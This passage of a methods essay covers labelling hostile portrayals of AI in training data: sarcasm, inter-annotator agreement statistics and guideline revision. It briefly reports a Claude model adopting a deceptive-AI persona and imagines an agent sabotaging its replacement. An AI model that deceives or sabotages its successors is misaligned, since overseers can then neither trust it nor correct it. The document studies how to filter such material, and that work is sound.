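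Annotators labelling training data should judge the text without using outside knowledge. A 2015 prediction about 2025 remains a prediction even if it has come true, because a language model learns from the words on the page. The rule also keeps agreement from depending on how closely each annotator follows the news. Li and colleagues gave their annotators this instruction, and the MIT team gave the same instruction to its two experts.

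A developer who wants to keep accurate warnings and drop false reports still needs to know what has actually happened. The guideline can provide a separate optional field for this, with the date someone last checked. Unlike the certainty label, this field will need updating.

### Whether to exempt documented harm

The main argument for exempting reports of documented harm is that they are true. Deleting them would remove knowledge of real failures that Raemon wanted models to keep. There is also little evidence that reports of accidents and frauds make a model misaligned. Tice and colleagues' experiments added documents about deception, power-seeking and other ways of escaping human control, so the results don't show whether a model learns anything bad from a story about a car crash.

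However, a document that records an AI deceiving someone is not much safer for being true. A model may learn from an accurate transcript just as it learns from an invented one, and perhaps more readily, since experiments with false documents found that models were more likely to believe plausible claims than absurd ones despite disclaimers. When a Claude model took on the persona of a deceptive AI, the likely source was real research published by Anthropic itself.

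An exemption would also be hard to apply. If annotators judge only the text, invented news stories would qualify for it, including the ones about misaligned AI that Tice and colleagues wrote. If annotators have to check the facts, labelling would be far too slow for a training corpus.

The intent-based definition removes most of this dispute, because reports of wrongful arrests, crashes and deepfake frauds don't get the label and so need no exemption. It leaves a smaller group of accounts, many from safety tests, in which a real system knowingly acted against people. Annotators should label these as hostile and record where each falls on the certainty scale. A developer can then decide whether to keep them, perhaps with a tag, without having anyone reread them.

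## Sarcasm and irony

The certainty scale works only if writers mean what they say. A forum user who writes "It has begun: my printer no longer takes orders from humans" is joking about a paper jam, but the words literally describe a rebellion.

Sarcasm sometimes reverses the literal meaning. Someone who writes "I'm sure the AI only wanted the launch codes for safekeeping" means that the AI's motives were bad. In other cases, such as "I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords" posted under a video of a robot vacuum cleaner stuck on a rug, the writer means neither the literal statement nor its opposite. In conversation, tone of voice or facial expression would usually reveal the sarcasm. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) points out that written text lacks these cues, so readers and programs have to rely heavily on context.

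### Irony as an echo

On the traditional account, an ironic speaker says one thing and means the opposite. This fits the launch codes example but not the overlords example, since the opposite of welcoming the overlords would be resisting them, and the writer doesn't mean that. Popa-Wyatt (2014) objects that the account also leaves out the mocking or critical attitude essential to irony.

Sperber and Wilson (1981), in *Irony and the Use-Mention Distinction*, proposed that an ironic speaker echoes a thought to distance herself from it. She attributes the thought to someone else, or to herself at another time, and implies that it is wrong or ridiculous. The overlords joke echoes the idea that machines are about to take over, and the stuck vacuum cleaner makes the idea look silly.

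Critics replied that it is often unclear whose thought the speaker is echoing. In *Irony and relevance*, Sperber and Wilson (1998) still maintained that irony is always an echo. A vague source is normal in jokes about AI. If someone jokes that a vacuum cleaner will rule the world, they are not echoing a prediction by anyone in particular, but readers know that some people worry about machines taking over.

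A rival theory, which Wilson (2006) describes in *The pragmatics of verbal irony*, is that an ironic speaker pretends to make a sincere statement and expects the audience to see through the pretence. Sperber (1984), in *Verbal Irony*, argued that pretence might describe parody but fails to explain many kinds of irony proper. Both ideas are useful here, because pretence explains parodies such as a mock press release from a machine uprising, and echo explains the overlords joke.

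The echoic account also explains why annotators struggle. An ironic sentence can match a sincere one word for word. To tell them apart, a reader has to recognise the thought being echoed and the writer's attitude to it, and the writer may have stated neither.

### Labelling four examples

Here are four invented posts:

1. "I, for one, welcome our new robot overlords," under the vacuum cleaner video.
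2. "The Provisional Machine Government is pleased to announce that all humans will enter storage by Friday. Parking is limited."
3. "My smart fridge ordered oat milk. It's testing us. First the milk, then the power grid, then the funerals." The writer thinks that fears about AI are absurd.
4. "I say goodnight to my phone now. When the machines take over they will check who was polite, and they will get rid of the rest of you." The writer means every word.

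| Post | Label by the author's intention | Label by a reader's likely understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Overlords joke | Not hostile | Not hostile |
| Mock press release | Hostile, invented | Hostile, invented |
| Post ridiculing doom | Hostile, author doesn't believe it | Hostile, author may well believe it |
| Sincere post that reads like parody | Hostile, author believes it | Hostile, author is probably joking |

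The hostility label is the same in both columns because it applies to invented portrayals and to ones the author rejects. Only the separate belief field changes. The overlords joke does not get the label because the only machine it is about is a vacuum cleaner stuck on a rug, although a program that relies on literal wording might flag it.

If the guideline exempted jokes, the last two posts would get opposite labels depending on whose view counted. *Scheming in the wild* gave clear jokes a score of 0, which makes sense in a search for real incidents. For training data, an exemption would make the label depend on the annotator's guess about whether the writer was joking.

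Annotators still can't ignore sarcasm altogether. The intent-based definition depends on what the machine was trying to do, so the launch codes remark is hostile only if the reader notices the sarcasm. When a writer is sarcastic about a machine's motives, annotators should base the label on the motive that readers would think the writer meant.

### What authors mean and what readers see

Researchers distinguish *intended* sarcasm, which the author meant, from *perceived* sarcasm, which the audience sees. Most datasets capture intention only indirectly, through tags such as #sarcasm or through annotators' judgments. The two methods can disagree badly. In one older Twitter collection, annotators judged 58% of the tweets that had carried a sarcasm tag to be non-sarcastic.

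That figure comes from *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019), which instead had Twitter users label their own tweets. Each user supplied one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets that they had already posted, explained why the sarcastic one was sarcastic, and rewrote it without the sarcasm. A linguist discarded sarcastic tweets with unclear or unjustified explanations. Three other people then labelled each tweet in a test set, and the majority view became the readers' label.

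| | Readers: sarcastic | Readers: not sarcastic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author: sarcastic | 61 | 26 | 87 |
| Author: not sarcastic | 50 | 322 | 372 |
| Total | 111 | 348 | 459 |

Readers missed 30% of the tweets that authors meant sarcastically, and 45% of the tweets that readers called sarcastic were sincere. Cohen's kappa between pairs of readers was only 0.36 to 0.39. In the table, kappa between the tweet authors and the readers' majority is about 0.51, so taking the majority of three readers helps somewhat.

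Shared background may also help annotators agree. Oprea and Magdy describe an earlier study in which Indian linguists relabelled tweets that Americans had labelled. Annotators disagreed more across nationalities than within them.

Oprea and Magdy conclude that third-party labels for sarcasm can't be trusted. They're right about studies of what people think about AI. The problem matters less for choosing training data, because a language model, like an annotator, has no access to the author. A model might pick up cues that annotators miss, but what readers understand still seems a better standard for this purpose than what the author intended.

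Annotators can also rate sarcasm on a scale instead of answering yes or no. The Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, from *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!* (2024), has about 7,000 replies that both their authors and outside observers rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a competition that used the corpus to study disagreement between raters.

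### Detection scores

The competitions usually report F1 for the sarcastic class. These scores are hard to compare, because a program that flags every text gets a higher F1 when more of the texts are sarcastic.

| Test | Share sarcastic or ironic | F1 from flagging everything | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.705 |
| iSarcasm | 19% | 0.32 | 0.364 |
| iSarcasmEval 2022, English | 14% | 0.25 | 0.605 |

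The first test was also easier than unfiltered tweets would be. Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018) removed tweets whose irony depended on further context from the test set for *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, which cut it from 958 to 784. On iSarcasm, where people labelled their own tweets, the best of the older models scored barely higher than flagging every tweet as sarcastic would.

iSarcasmEval also used authors' labels. Abu Farha, Oprea and colleagues (2022), in *SemEval-2022 Task 6*, report a best F1 of 0.605 for English and 0.563 for Arabic. When systems saw a sarcastic text beside a plain rewrite of it, the best ones picked out the sarcastic version 87% of the time in English and 93% in Arabic. Unfortunately, web pages don't come with a plain rewrite of each joke.

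In *Assessing how hyperparameters impact Large Language Models' sarcasm detection performance* (2025), the best version of GPT-4, given no training examples, reached about 70% accuracy on Reddit politics comments, half of which were sarcastic. Most of the older, simpler systems in the comparison did better.

*RAM-SD* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on the 2018 tweets and three other datasets. It reports macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for both classes, so its scores aren't comparable with those in the table above.

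| System | 2018 tweets | Average of four datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.2% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 55.8% | 55.7% |
| Several GPT-4o agents | 80.9% | 75.1% |
| The same agents with similar labelled examples | 87.1% | 77.7% |

The agents examine different things, such as exaggeration or a clash with common knowledge, and a final step combines their findings. The labelled examples helped on tweets but not on dialogue from television shows, where the full system scored 69.3%.

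*World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents* (Inoshita and Mizuno, 2025) also divides the task into parts. Its program scores the literal tone of a sentence, generates a likely situation, and estimates how people would normally feel about that situation. Opposite signs for the tone and the expected feeling suggest sarcasm. This method would suit the launch codes remark, which uses kind words about an alarming event. The fridge post has no such clash, because its words are gloomy and unwanted milk is a nuisance, so the program would have to rely on its separate score for the writer's intention.

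Sorting sarcasm into kinds is even harder. Gemini 2.5 had the best macro-F1 in *Sarc7* (2025), about 0.37 across seven kinds. None of these studies tested a model released in 2026. Current models are probably a good deal better, but no model can use a cue that is missing from the text.

### Missing context

One reply in a 2020 competition, "Man, I've seen more than that on a Friday night!", makes little sense unless the reader knows that the thread is about a boat carrying five tonnes of cocaine.

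*Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)* (Wallace, Choe and colleagues, 2014) measured how often people need context to judge whether a comment is ironic. Three students labelled 3,020 Reddit comments and could ask to see the surrounding thread, the linked page or the author's earlier comments. On average, they asked for context on 30% of comments, and more often on those that at least one of them eventually judged ironic. After seeing the context, one student changed 86 labels from ironic to not ironic. A simple classifier that saw only the comments tended to mislabel the ones for which the students had requested context.

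Evidence that context helps programs is more mixed. *A Report on the 2020 Sarcasm Detection Shared Task* (Ghosh, Vajpayee and Muresan, 2020) lists a winning F1 of 0.834 on Reddit for a system that used earlier turns of the conversation, compared with 0.679 for a system that used only the reply. But the winner also trained on extra data, and two other systems that used earlier turns scored only 0.603 and 0.585. The winning team found almost no further gain beyond three turns, so a detector may not need the whole thread.

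A training corpus may not preserve even three turns of a conversation, because plain-text extraction can drop the video and the layout that shows who is replying to whom. Without the vacuum cleaner, the first example contains only a comment welcoming robot overlords. Corpus builders who want reliable sarcasm labels should therefore label forum pages before extraction, or at least keep each comment together with the post it replies to.

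### How much sarcasm there is

Reddit users often mark sarcasm by ending a comment with "/s". *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm* (Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli, 2017) found the tag on about 0.25% of 533 million comments by users who knew the convention. Most sarcasm goes untagged. *Representing Social Media Users for Sarcasm Detection* (2018) notes that authors tag sarcasm they fear readers might otherwise miss. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 untagged comments by hand and judged ten (2%) to be clearly sarcastic, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily be 1% or 4%. They also left out replies to sarcastic comments, which are often sarcastic themselves. In a separate corpus of online arguments, the rate of sarcasm was 12%.

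None of these corpora measures sarcasm in text about AI, and none covers news or books. Forum discussion of AI is argumentative and has its own stock jokes, so a reasonable guess is that 5% to 10% of comments are sarcastic. The rate in news reports is probably below 1%, except on satire sites and in opinion columns. Novels contain plenty of sarcasm, but a character's sarcastic remark rarely changes whether the AI in the story is hostile.

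An exemption for jokes looks even worse when sarcasm is rare. Suppose that 120 of 1,000 hostile forum comments are sarcastic, and annotators make mistakes at the same rates as the iSarcasm readers. They would correctly exempt 84 jokes and wrongly exempt 118 sincere comments. If only 20 of the comments were sarcastic, they would exempt 14 jokes and 132 sincere comments.

Sarcasm is a minor problem for the hostility label. Most jokes about killer machines still describe killer machines, and a passing joke in a long thread wouldn't make hostile AI one of the document's main themes. Sarcasm causes problems mostly in short posts and when it is about a machine's motives.

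Sarcasm is a bigger problem for anyone measuring what the public thinks of AI. Van Hee and colleagues cite a 2014 competition in which sentiment classifiers reached an F1 of up to 0.71 on ordinary tweets but only 0.29 to 0.57 on ironic ones. A survey that used such classifiers on forum posts could easily count people who mock the fear of AI as people who share it.

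## How far annotators agree, and what a better guideline changes

Annotators often disagreed about sarcasm and about the register of web pages, even though the labels in both studies were fairly common. Hostile portrayals of AI are probably much rarer in a web corpus. When a label is rare, some measures of agreement look excellent even if annotators disagree about half of the documents they mark.

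### Four measures of agreement

Suppose two annotators, Ana and Ben, read the same 10,000 documents. Each marks 200 of them (2%) as hostile, and their marks overlap on 100 documents.

| | Ben: hostile | Ben: not hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: hostile | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Ana: not hostile | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

*Percentage agreement* is the share of documents that both people label the same way, which here is 9,800 out of 10,000, or 98%. But someone who labelled every document "not hostile" without reading any of them would also agree with Ana 98% of the time.

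*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with what two people would reach if they used each label as often as Ana and Ben did, but at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

By chance, both would label 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the documents "hostile" and 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604 "not hostile". Chance agreement is therefore 0.9608, and kappa is (0.98 − 0.9608) ÷ (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49, compared with 0 for the person who read nothing.

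*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For Ana and Ben, alpha is also 0.49. Researchers use alpha because it can handle more than two annotators, missing labels, and scales on which small disagreements should count less than large ones. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) needed all three features because its 16 volunteers worked in changing pairs and scored reports on an ordered scale.

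*Positive agreement* leaves out the documents that neither person marked. It is twice the number of documents both people marked, divided by the total number of marks, so here it is 200 ÷ 400, or 50%. If Ana marks a document, there is a 50% chance that Ben marks it too.

A developer who plans to delete documents should look at positive agreement first, because neither annotator's labels would lead to deleting the 9,700 easy documents. Adding or removing easy documents also changes kappa but not positive agreement. If researchers keep the 300 documents that Ana or Ben marked but only 300 of the others, percentage agreement drops to 67% and kappa to 0.25, although neither annotator has changed any labels. Kappas from two studies are therefore hard to compare unless the label was about equally common in both.

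But positive agreement takes many marked documents to estimate. In a random sample of 1,000, Ana and Ben would have marked about 30 different documents between them, with both marking about 10 of those. With so few, the actual positive agreement could be anywhere from about a third to two thirds. It makes more sense to have two people label a sample with extra documents about AI, and to publish how the sample was put together.

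All this happens in real data. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025), three raters judged whether each of 924 chatbot messages showed various human-like behaviours. They agreed 95.57% of the time on whether a message explicitly mentioned a friendship or romance with the user, but alpha was 0.101. They agreed less often on whether a message claimed a personal history (87.45%), but alpha was much higher (0.616). In *A German Gold-Standard Dataset for Sentiment Analysis in Software Engineering* (2025), fear appeared in 0.13% of developers' statements and had very high agreement but one of the lowest kappas.

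Researchers often want a minimum score for agreement, and *AlignSurvey* (2025) cites 0.60 for kappa and 0.67 for alpha. Ana and Ben would score below both. These minimums are conventions, and a kappa of 0.55 might be high enough for estimating how common a label is but too low for deciding which documents to delete.

### Measurements on text about AI

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) notes that there is still little large-scale research on how people write about AI. No published study seems to report annotator agreement on hostile portrayals of AI specifically. The closest figures come from studies of news.

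In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2017) collected more than 8,000 *New York Times* paragraphs from 1986 to 2016 that mentioned AI or robots. For each paragraph, three paid workers rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was, and ticked any of 15 hopes and concerns it expressed.

The workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had anything to do with AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. If the workers' answers split the same way, they would agree 56% to 63% of the time by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.2 to 0.3.

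One of the concerns was military applications, such as robotic soldiers and killer drones. Fast and Horvitz read every paragraph that at least one worker had marked as expressing this concern and decided which ones did, which let them compare ways of counting the workers' votes.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Two of three | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| All three | 1.00 | 0.18 |

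The recall of 1.00 is guaranteed, because Fast and Horvitz didn't look for paragraphs that all three workers had missed. Even so, a majority vote would have lost 41% of the correct paragraphs. Calculated from the table, positive agreement between two workers was about 47%, which is slightly worse than Ana and Ben's and poor for such a concrete topic. Fast and Horvitz decided to accept a single vote, partly because some concerns were rare. Loss of control over AI, the concern closest to a hostile portrayal, came up only 231 times in thirty years of coverage.

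*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* has more useful statistics because it reports both percentage agreement and kappa. Two annotators sorted 400 news sentences about AI and danger into three classes: AI as the source of danger, AI in a positive role, and neutral or inconclusive. Half of the sentences were from before ChatGPT's release.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
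| Percentage agreement | 78.5% | 81.5% |
| Chance agreement | 34% | 49% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.675 | 0.637 |

Agreement rose after ChatGPT, but kappa fell because chance agreement, calculated from the study's totals, rose too. Before ChatGPT, both annotators spread the sentences fairly evenly over the three classes. Afterwards they put 128 and 135 of 200 sentences in the danger class, and two people who both choose one class about two thirds of the time will often agree by chance. Someone who saw only the kappas might conclude that the annotators had become less careful, but the main change was in the news.

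Counts in the study's appendix hint at where the two annotators disagreed. For the earlier sentences, the annotator with a computer science background put 16 in a category for fictional references and AI output, and six in one for specific reported cases. The annotator from the social sciences put none in either, but labelled 68 sentences inconclusive or balanced, compared with the computer scientist's 44. From these totals, it looks as if one annotator saw fiction or a real incident where the other saw nothing definite. The study also classes fictional danger as neutral, so a sentence about a murderous computer in a novel wouldn't count towards its danger class.

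The same two people agreed less on how human-like a sentence made AI appear, with a kappa of 0.545 for sentences from before ChatGPT and 0.425 for later ones. For the later sentences, they gave the same label only 59.5% of the time overall, although their totals for "high anthropomorphism" were almost equal, at 64 and 63. This suggests that annotators may also disagree when they apply the intent-based definition, which requires them to judge whether a text presents a system as knowing what it is doing.

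More recent studies suggest that agreement depends heavily on how concrete the question is. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) had two people label 444 sentences about AI risk from American companies' annual filings. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) compared coders on 100 Reddit posts.

| Text | What annotators looked for | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa |
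|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Legal risk | 90% | 0.80 |
| Company filings | Competitive risk | 82% | 0.60 |
| Company filings | Reputational risk | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Company filings | Societal risk | 93% | 0.82 |
| Reddit posts | Discussion of AI detectors | Not given | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Reddit posts | AI's potential to help | Not given | 0.24 |

Reputational risk has the highest percentage agreement but only the third-highest kappa of the four, because it was the rarest. In the Reddit rows, agreement is higher on the more concrete question. Whether a post discusses software that detects AI writing is close to a matter of fact, while "potential to help" requires annotators to judge what the writer is implying. "Hostile", if left undefined, requires the same kind of judgement.

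Some studies of AI news measure only how well a language model's labels match people's. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, had GPT-4o sort summaries of harm into seven kinds of risk, and it matched their own labels with an average F1 of 0.90. Its lowest score (0.76) was for the category that includes people losing autonomy to AI. These are good results for a classifier, but they don't show whether two people would have chosen the same labels.

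### Slips, vague rules and defensible readings

A low kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, trace disagreement about toxic comments to differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and randomness. They add that giving raters more context, expertise or time reduces only some of this disagreement.

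Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about a 40-page report. Ben may have skipped page 31, where a software agent sabotages its replacement, a slip he will correct as soon as Ana shows him the page. They may disagree about whether a spam filter counts as AI, in which case the guideline is vague and needs rewriting. Or they may accept the same rule but read an ambiguous scene differently. In that case, neither has made a mistake, and more rules won't help much.

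The disagreements over military paragraphs look mostly like oversights, which are easy to make with 15 boxes to consider. Whenever two workers ticked the military box, they were right, so the workers apparently shared an idea of what belonged there.

Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) investigated the causes of disagreement directly in *ToxiREX*. Three annotators answered a chain of questions about each Reddit comment, including whom it was about and what it implied. Agreement for English was poor, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.35 for whether a comment was toxic, 0.13 for sarcasm and −0.15 for stereotypes.

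The annotators then reviewed 47 comments alongside one another's answers. Depending on the question, all three had originally given the same answer for 34% to 82% of the comments. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where different answers were equally right, the figure was at least 72% for every question. In one such case, a comment about an earthquake in Turkey described both harm to Muslim Turks and bad behaviour by the president, and two annotators had each recorded a different one. Most of the remaining disagreements came from readings that the other annotators didn't share but accepted as valid.

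This is encouraging, but the exercise provides little evidence about disputes over the main label, because Schouten and colleagues chose comments on which the annotators already agreed about toxicity. The annotators also judged their own disagreements, and it is easier to concede that a colleague's reading is valid than to insist that it's wrong. Two people who record different villains in a story about a rogue AI may both be right, but if they disagree about whether the story is a hostile portrayal, one of them would delete it and the other would keep it.

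Language models also produce different but acceptable answers. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had GPT-4o and Gemini extract moral keywords from news stories. Human raters found 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant. But the models' lists of their ten most frequent keywords had an overlap score of only 0.32, where identical lists would score 1.

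Some disagreement between annotators may be systematic. *ARGUS* (2026) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.40 for annotators deciding whether online comments were stories. When the researchers split the annotators into two groups by who agreed with whom, kappa rose to 0.50 in one group and 0.61 in the other. They take this as evidence of two consistent ideas of what a story is. They may be right, but grouping people by how much they agree will raise agreement within the groups even if the differences are random. A better test would be whether the same groups still agree on new comments.

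When two annotators disagree about whether a text is a hostile portrayal, the quotations they attached to their labels can help to show why. Each annotator sees the other's quotation and may change their answer. If one does, their original label was probably a slip. If neither does, someone asks which rule each was applying.

### One-line definitions and detailed guidelines

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that dataset builders should decide what they want from annotators before they start. A *descriptive* guideline asks for the annotators' own views, so the result is a kind of survey. A *prescriptive* guideline sets out one view and asks everyone to apply it, whether or not they share it. Many datasets do neither, so their labels don't work as a survey or follow a consistent rule.

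Someone studying how the public sees AI should use a descriptive guideline. A developer choosing training data needs a prescriptive one, because a classifier has to apply the same rule to millions of documents.

Three groups of 20 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in a test of how much the guideline matters.

| What the group received | Percentage agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
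|---|---|---|
| A question about their personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

In the second row, annotators given a short definition of hate speech agreed no more than those asked how they felt, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues suggest that people who get little instruction fall back on their own views. The same could happen with annotators given only a single sentence about AI acting against people.

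A guideline for labelling hostile AI probably wouldn't match the 0.78 for hate speech in tweets. Tweets are short enough that annotators don't miss a relevant passage deep in the text, and hate speech is a more familiar idea than an AI that knowingly acts against people. Detailed guidelines also take a lot of work, require writers who know the material, and always leave some cases to personal judgement. But outsiders can read a written guideline and object to it, a benefit that kappa doesn't measure.

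### Smaller questions

Annotators can also answer several narrow questions, with a formula determining the label from their answers. Otmakhova and Frermann (2025), in *Narrative Media Framing in Political Discourse*, tried this on news about climate change. Annotators identified the hero, villain and victim of an article, which of them the article focused on, whether it fuelled or resolved a conflict, and what attitude to society it expressed. Each combination of answers corresponded to one of 16 narrative frames, such as one in which nature will recover without any help.

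Annotators agreed 37% of the time when they chose directly from descriptions of the 16 frames, and 63% of the time when the frames came from their answers to the smaller questions. The smaller questions were also faster to answer, because annotators didn't have to keep 16 descriptions in mind.

Alpha for the individual questions ranged from 0.67 to 0.82. It was lowest for the question about the villain, which is unfortunate because asking whether an AI is the villain is close to asking whether the text is a hostile portrayal.

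A single question about attitude can miss a mixed view. In one statement from *Why They Disagree* (2025), the speaker thought that current AI risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems being too capable. Two language models sorted such statements by topic and attitude, and labelled this one optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about reliability. A person who had to choose one attitude for the whole statement could reasonably pick either. Some of the disagreement over optimism in the *New York Times* study may have arisen this way.

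Annotators can still disagree after the label is split into separate questions. If two annotators agree on each of four questions 95% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will give identical answers to all four only about 81% of the time. Many of those differences won't affect the label, because if a document must pass all four questions to count as hostile and clearly fails one, a disagreement about another doesn't change the result. The disagreements that do affect the label are in borderline documents, where the separate answers show which question needs revising.

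ToxiREX also used small questions, and most of its kappas were low. One reason is that annotators first chose what they took to be a comment's main implication, then answered the later questions about it. If two annotators chose different implications, nearly all their later answers could differ too. For hostile portrayals, annotators should settle on the passage first and then answer questions about it.

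### "Unclear" answers and split votes

Annotators disagree even about which texts are unclear, although letting them answer "unclear" seems a sensible way to spare them from guessing. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two people sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety into several categories, one of them for posts that fitted nowhere else. Kappa was 0.378, and the leftover category was the least reliable. Kappa rose to 0.514 when the researchers counted only the 513 posts that both annotators had put in one of the other categories. They describe this as a diagnosis of where the disagreement lay, not an estimate of how well a revised guideline would do. Reporting the higher figure as an improvement would be misleading, because it leaves out almost half of the posts.

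The two annotators of AI news had the same problem with their inconclusive category. "Unclear" works better as a request for help. The annotator gives a reason, such as missing context or a gap in the rules, and a second person looks at the document. The document stays in the sample and in the agreement figures.

Some votes will still be split after a team corrects annotators' mistakes and fixes the guideline. The team can keep the distribution of these votes, called a *soft label*, instead of taking the majority. A document that two of three annotators marked as hostile then gets 0.67 instead of 1, and the team can train a classifier directly on these values.

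When two or three of the three workers labelled a paragraph as being about military applications, the label was always correct, and when only one did, it was still correct about 64% of the time. A majority vote would treat a paragraph with one vote exactly like a paragraph with none. A soft label would give it 0.33, which is also too low, because the other two workers had probably just missed something. Soft labels work best after annotators have had the chance to correct their slips. If the labels are meant to represent the views of a whole population, they also need more annotators than most projects can afford, since three votes are a very small sample.

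This lets a developer decide later how many annotators must mark a document before it is deleted or tagged. The same votes could support deleting only the documents that every annotator marked, and tagging those that at least one annotator marked.

### A guideline entry before and after revision

Here is the sort of entry that a team might write on its first attempt:

> Mark the document if it portrays AI as hostile or dangerous. If you are not sure, use your judgement.

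A revised entry for the intent-based definition could look like this:

> Quote the passage in which an AI comes closest to acting against people. Then answer four questions. The document is a hostile AI portrayal only if all four answers are yes.
>
> 1. Does the text present an artificial system that makes its own decisions? Count androids and ships' computers, whatever the text calls them. Do not count remote-controlled machines, companies or aliens.
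> 2. Does the system harm people or take away their control over their own affairs, or plan to do either? Disobeying an order is not enough.
> 3. Does the text state or clearly imply that the system knows about the harm or loss of control and goes ahead anyway? If the text leaves this open, answer no and tick "motive unclear".
> 4. Is this a main theme of the document? A passing comparison is not enough.
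>
> Treat fiction, jokes and warnings like any other text, and rely only on the text. Record in the separate fields whether the events are invented, how certain they are, and whether the author approves of them.

The entry is ten times as long and would go on to give examples. The next table shows how the entry might change the labels of four invented documents.

| Document | First entry | Revised entry |
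|---|---|---|
| News report of a warehouse robot that injures a worker after a sensor fails | Ana: yes, it's dangerous. Ben: no, it was an accident. | No, because of question 3 |
| Novel in which a ship's computer murders the crew | Ana: yes. Ben: no, it's only a story. | Yes |
| Column calling hiring software a menace | Ana: yes. Ben: no, the software has no aims. | No, because of question 3 |
| Short story in which a computer seals a hatch with a sailor outside, and may or may not know he is there | Ana: yes. Ben: no. | Ana: yes, the story implies that it knew. Ben: no, motive unclear. |

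The disagreements in the first three rows came from a vague rule, and the revision settles them. In the last row, both readings are defensible. Changing "clearly imply" to "state" would end that disagreement, but annotators could then no longer apply the label to stories that imply a machine's motives without stating them, so it is better to keep both votes.

A reasonable guess is that real annotators using the revised entry would reach a kappa between 0.6 and 0.75 on a sample of documents about AI. Annotators reached 0.64 and 0.68 on the danger sentences, and 0.78 with detailed rules for hate speech, but question 3 needs the kind of judgement about AI minds on which the news annotators reached only 0.43 to 0.55. If kappa were 0.65 in a corpus where each annotator marked 2% of documents, positive agreement would be about 66%, so one annotator would not mark about a third of the documents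 that the other marked.

### Agreement bought by measuring less

A sceptic could object that the revised entry gets its agreement by leaving out the difficult part of the first one, which was judging danger. People can always raise kappa by replacing what they care about with something easier to see.

In *Threat Amplified, Blame Restrained* (2026), two coders labelled the sentiment of news about a measles outbreak in Bangladesh. Kappa was 0.37 with three classes and 0.78 with two. The coders had disagreed mostly about whether headlines on the response to the outbreak were neutral or positive, a distinction the two-class scale did not make. The two-class labels are therefore suitable for studying how negative the coverage was, but not for studying praise for the government.

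Narrowing can also happen without anyone planning it. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), people who labelled Icelandic blog comments agreed well on which ones expressed sympathy (alpha 0.83), but a language model's labels agreed poorly with theirs (kappa 0.24). The researchers suggest that the annotators may have understood the word more narrowly than the model did, though the model may simply have been bad at the task. Alpha can be high even when annotators all recognise only the most obvious forms of sympathy.

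Suppose that, under a revised guideline, Ana and Ben each mark 100 of the 10,000 documents instead of 200, and 80 of these are the same. Kappa rises from 0.49 to 0.80, but the number of documents marked by at least one of them falls from 300 to 120. The revision is an improvement if the 180 dropped documents are mostly about car accidents and complaints about hiring software, but not if they include stories in which a computer quietly lets people die, even though kappa is higher.

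After revising the guideline, a team should first read the documents that have lost their label. It can also prepare a check before anyone drafts the rules, by asking people who won't be labelling to pick about 50 documents that they would least want a model to imitate, including some that use none of the usual vocabulary. Each new version of the guideline should still lead annotators to label most of these documents. If it doesn't, a higher kappa is not enough reason to prefer it.

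As for the sceptic's example, the intent-based definition is meant to leave out danger, and only a training experiment could show whether that choice is right.

Language models used as annotators can also agree without being right. *Structural Dependence, Imitation or Herding?* (2026) had a Claude model label the same 300 news articles three times in fresh contexts, and set a minimum alpha of 0.80 across the three passes. It acknowledges that, without a human check, this "shows consistency, not validity". A model that misreads question 3 the same way every time would pass with an alpha of 1.

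## What stance detection shows

Nobody seems to have measured how consistently people or programs recognise hostile portrayals of AI, so any estimate has to rely on results from a related task. The closest one with a long record is stance detection, in which an annotator or a program labels the author of a text as for a given target, against it, or neither. The target can be a person, policy, product or idea.

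### A text and a target

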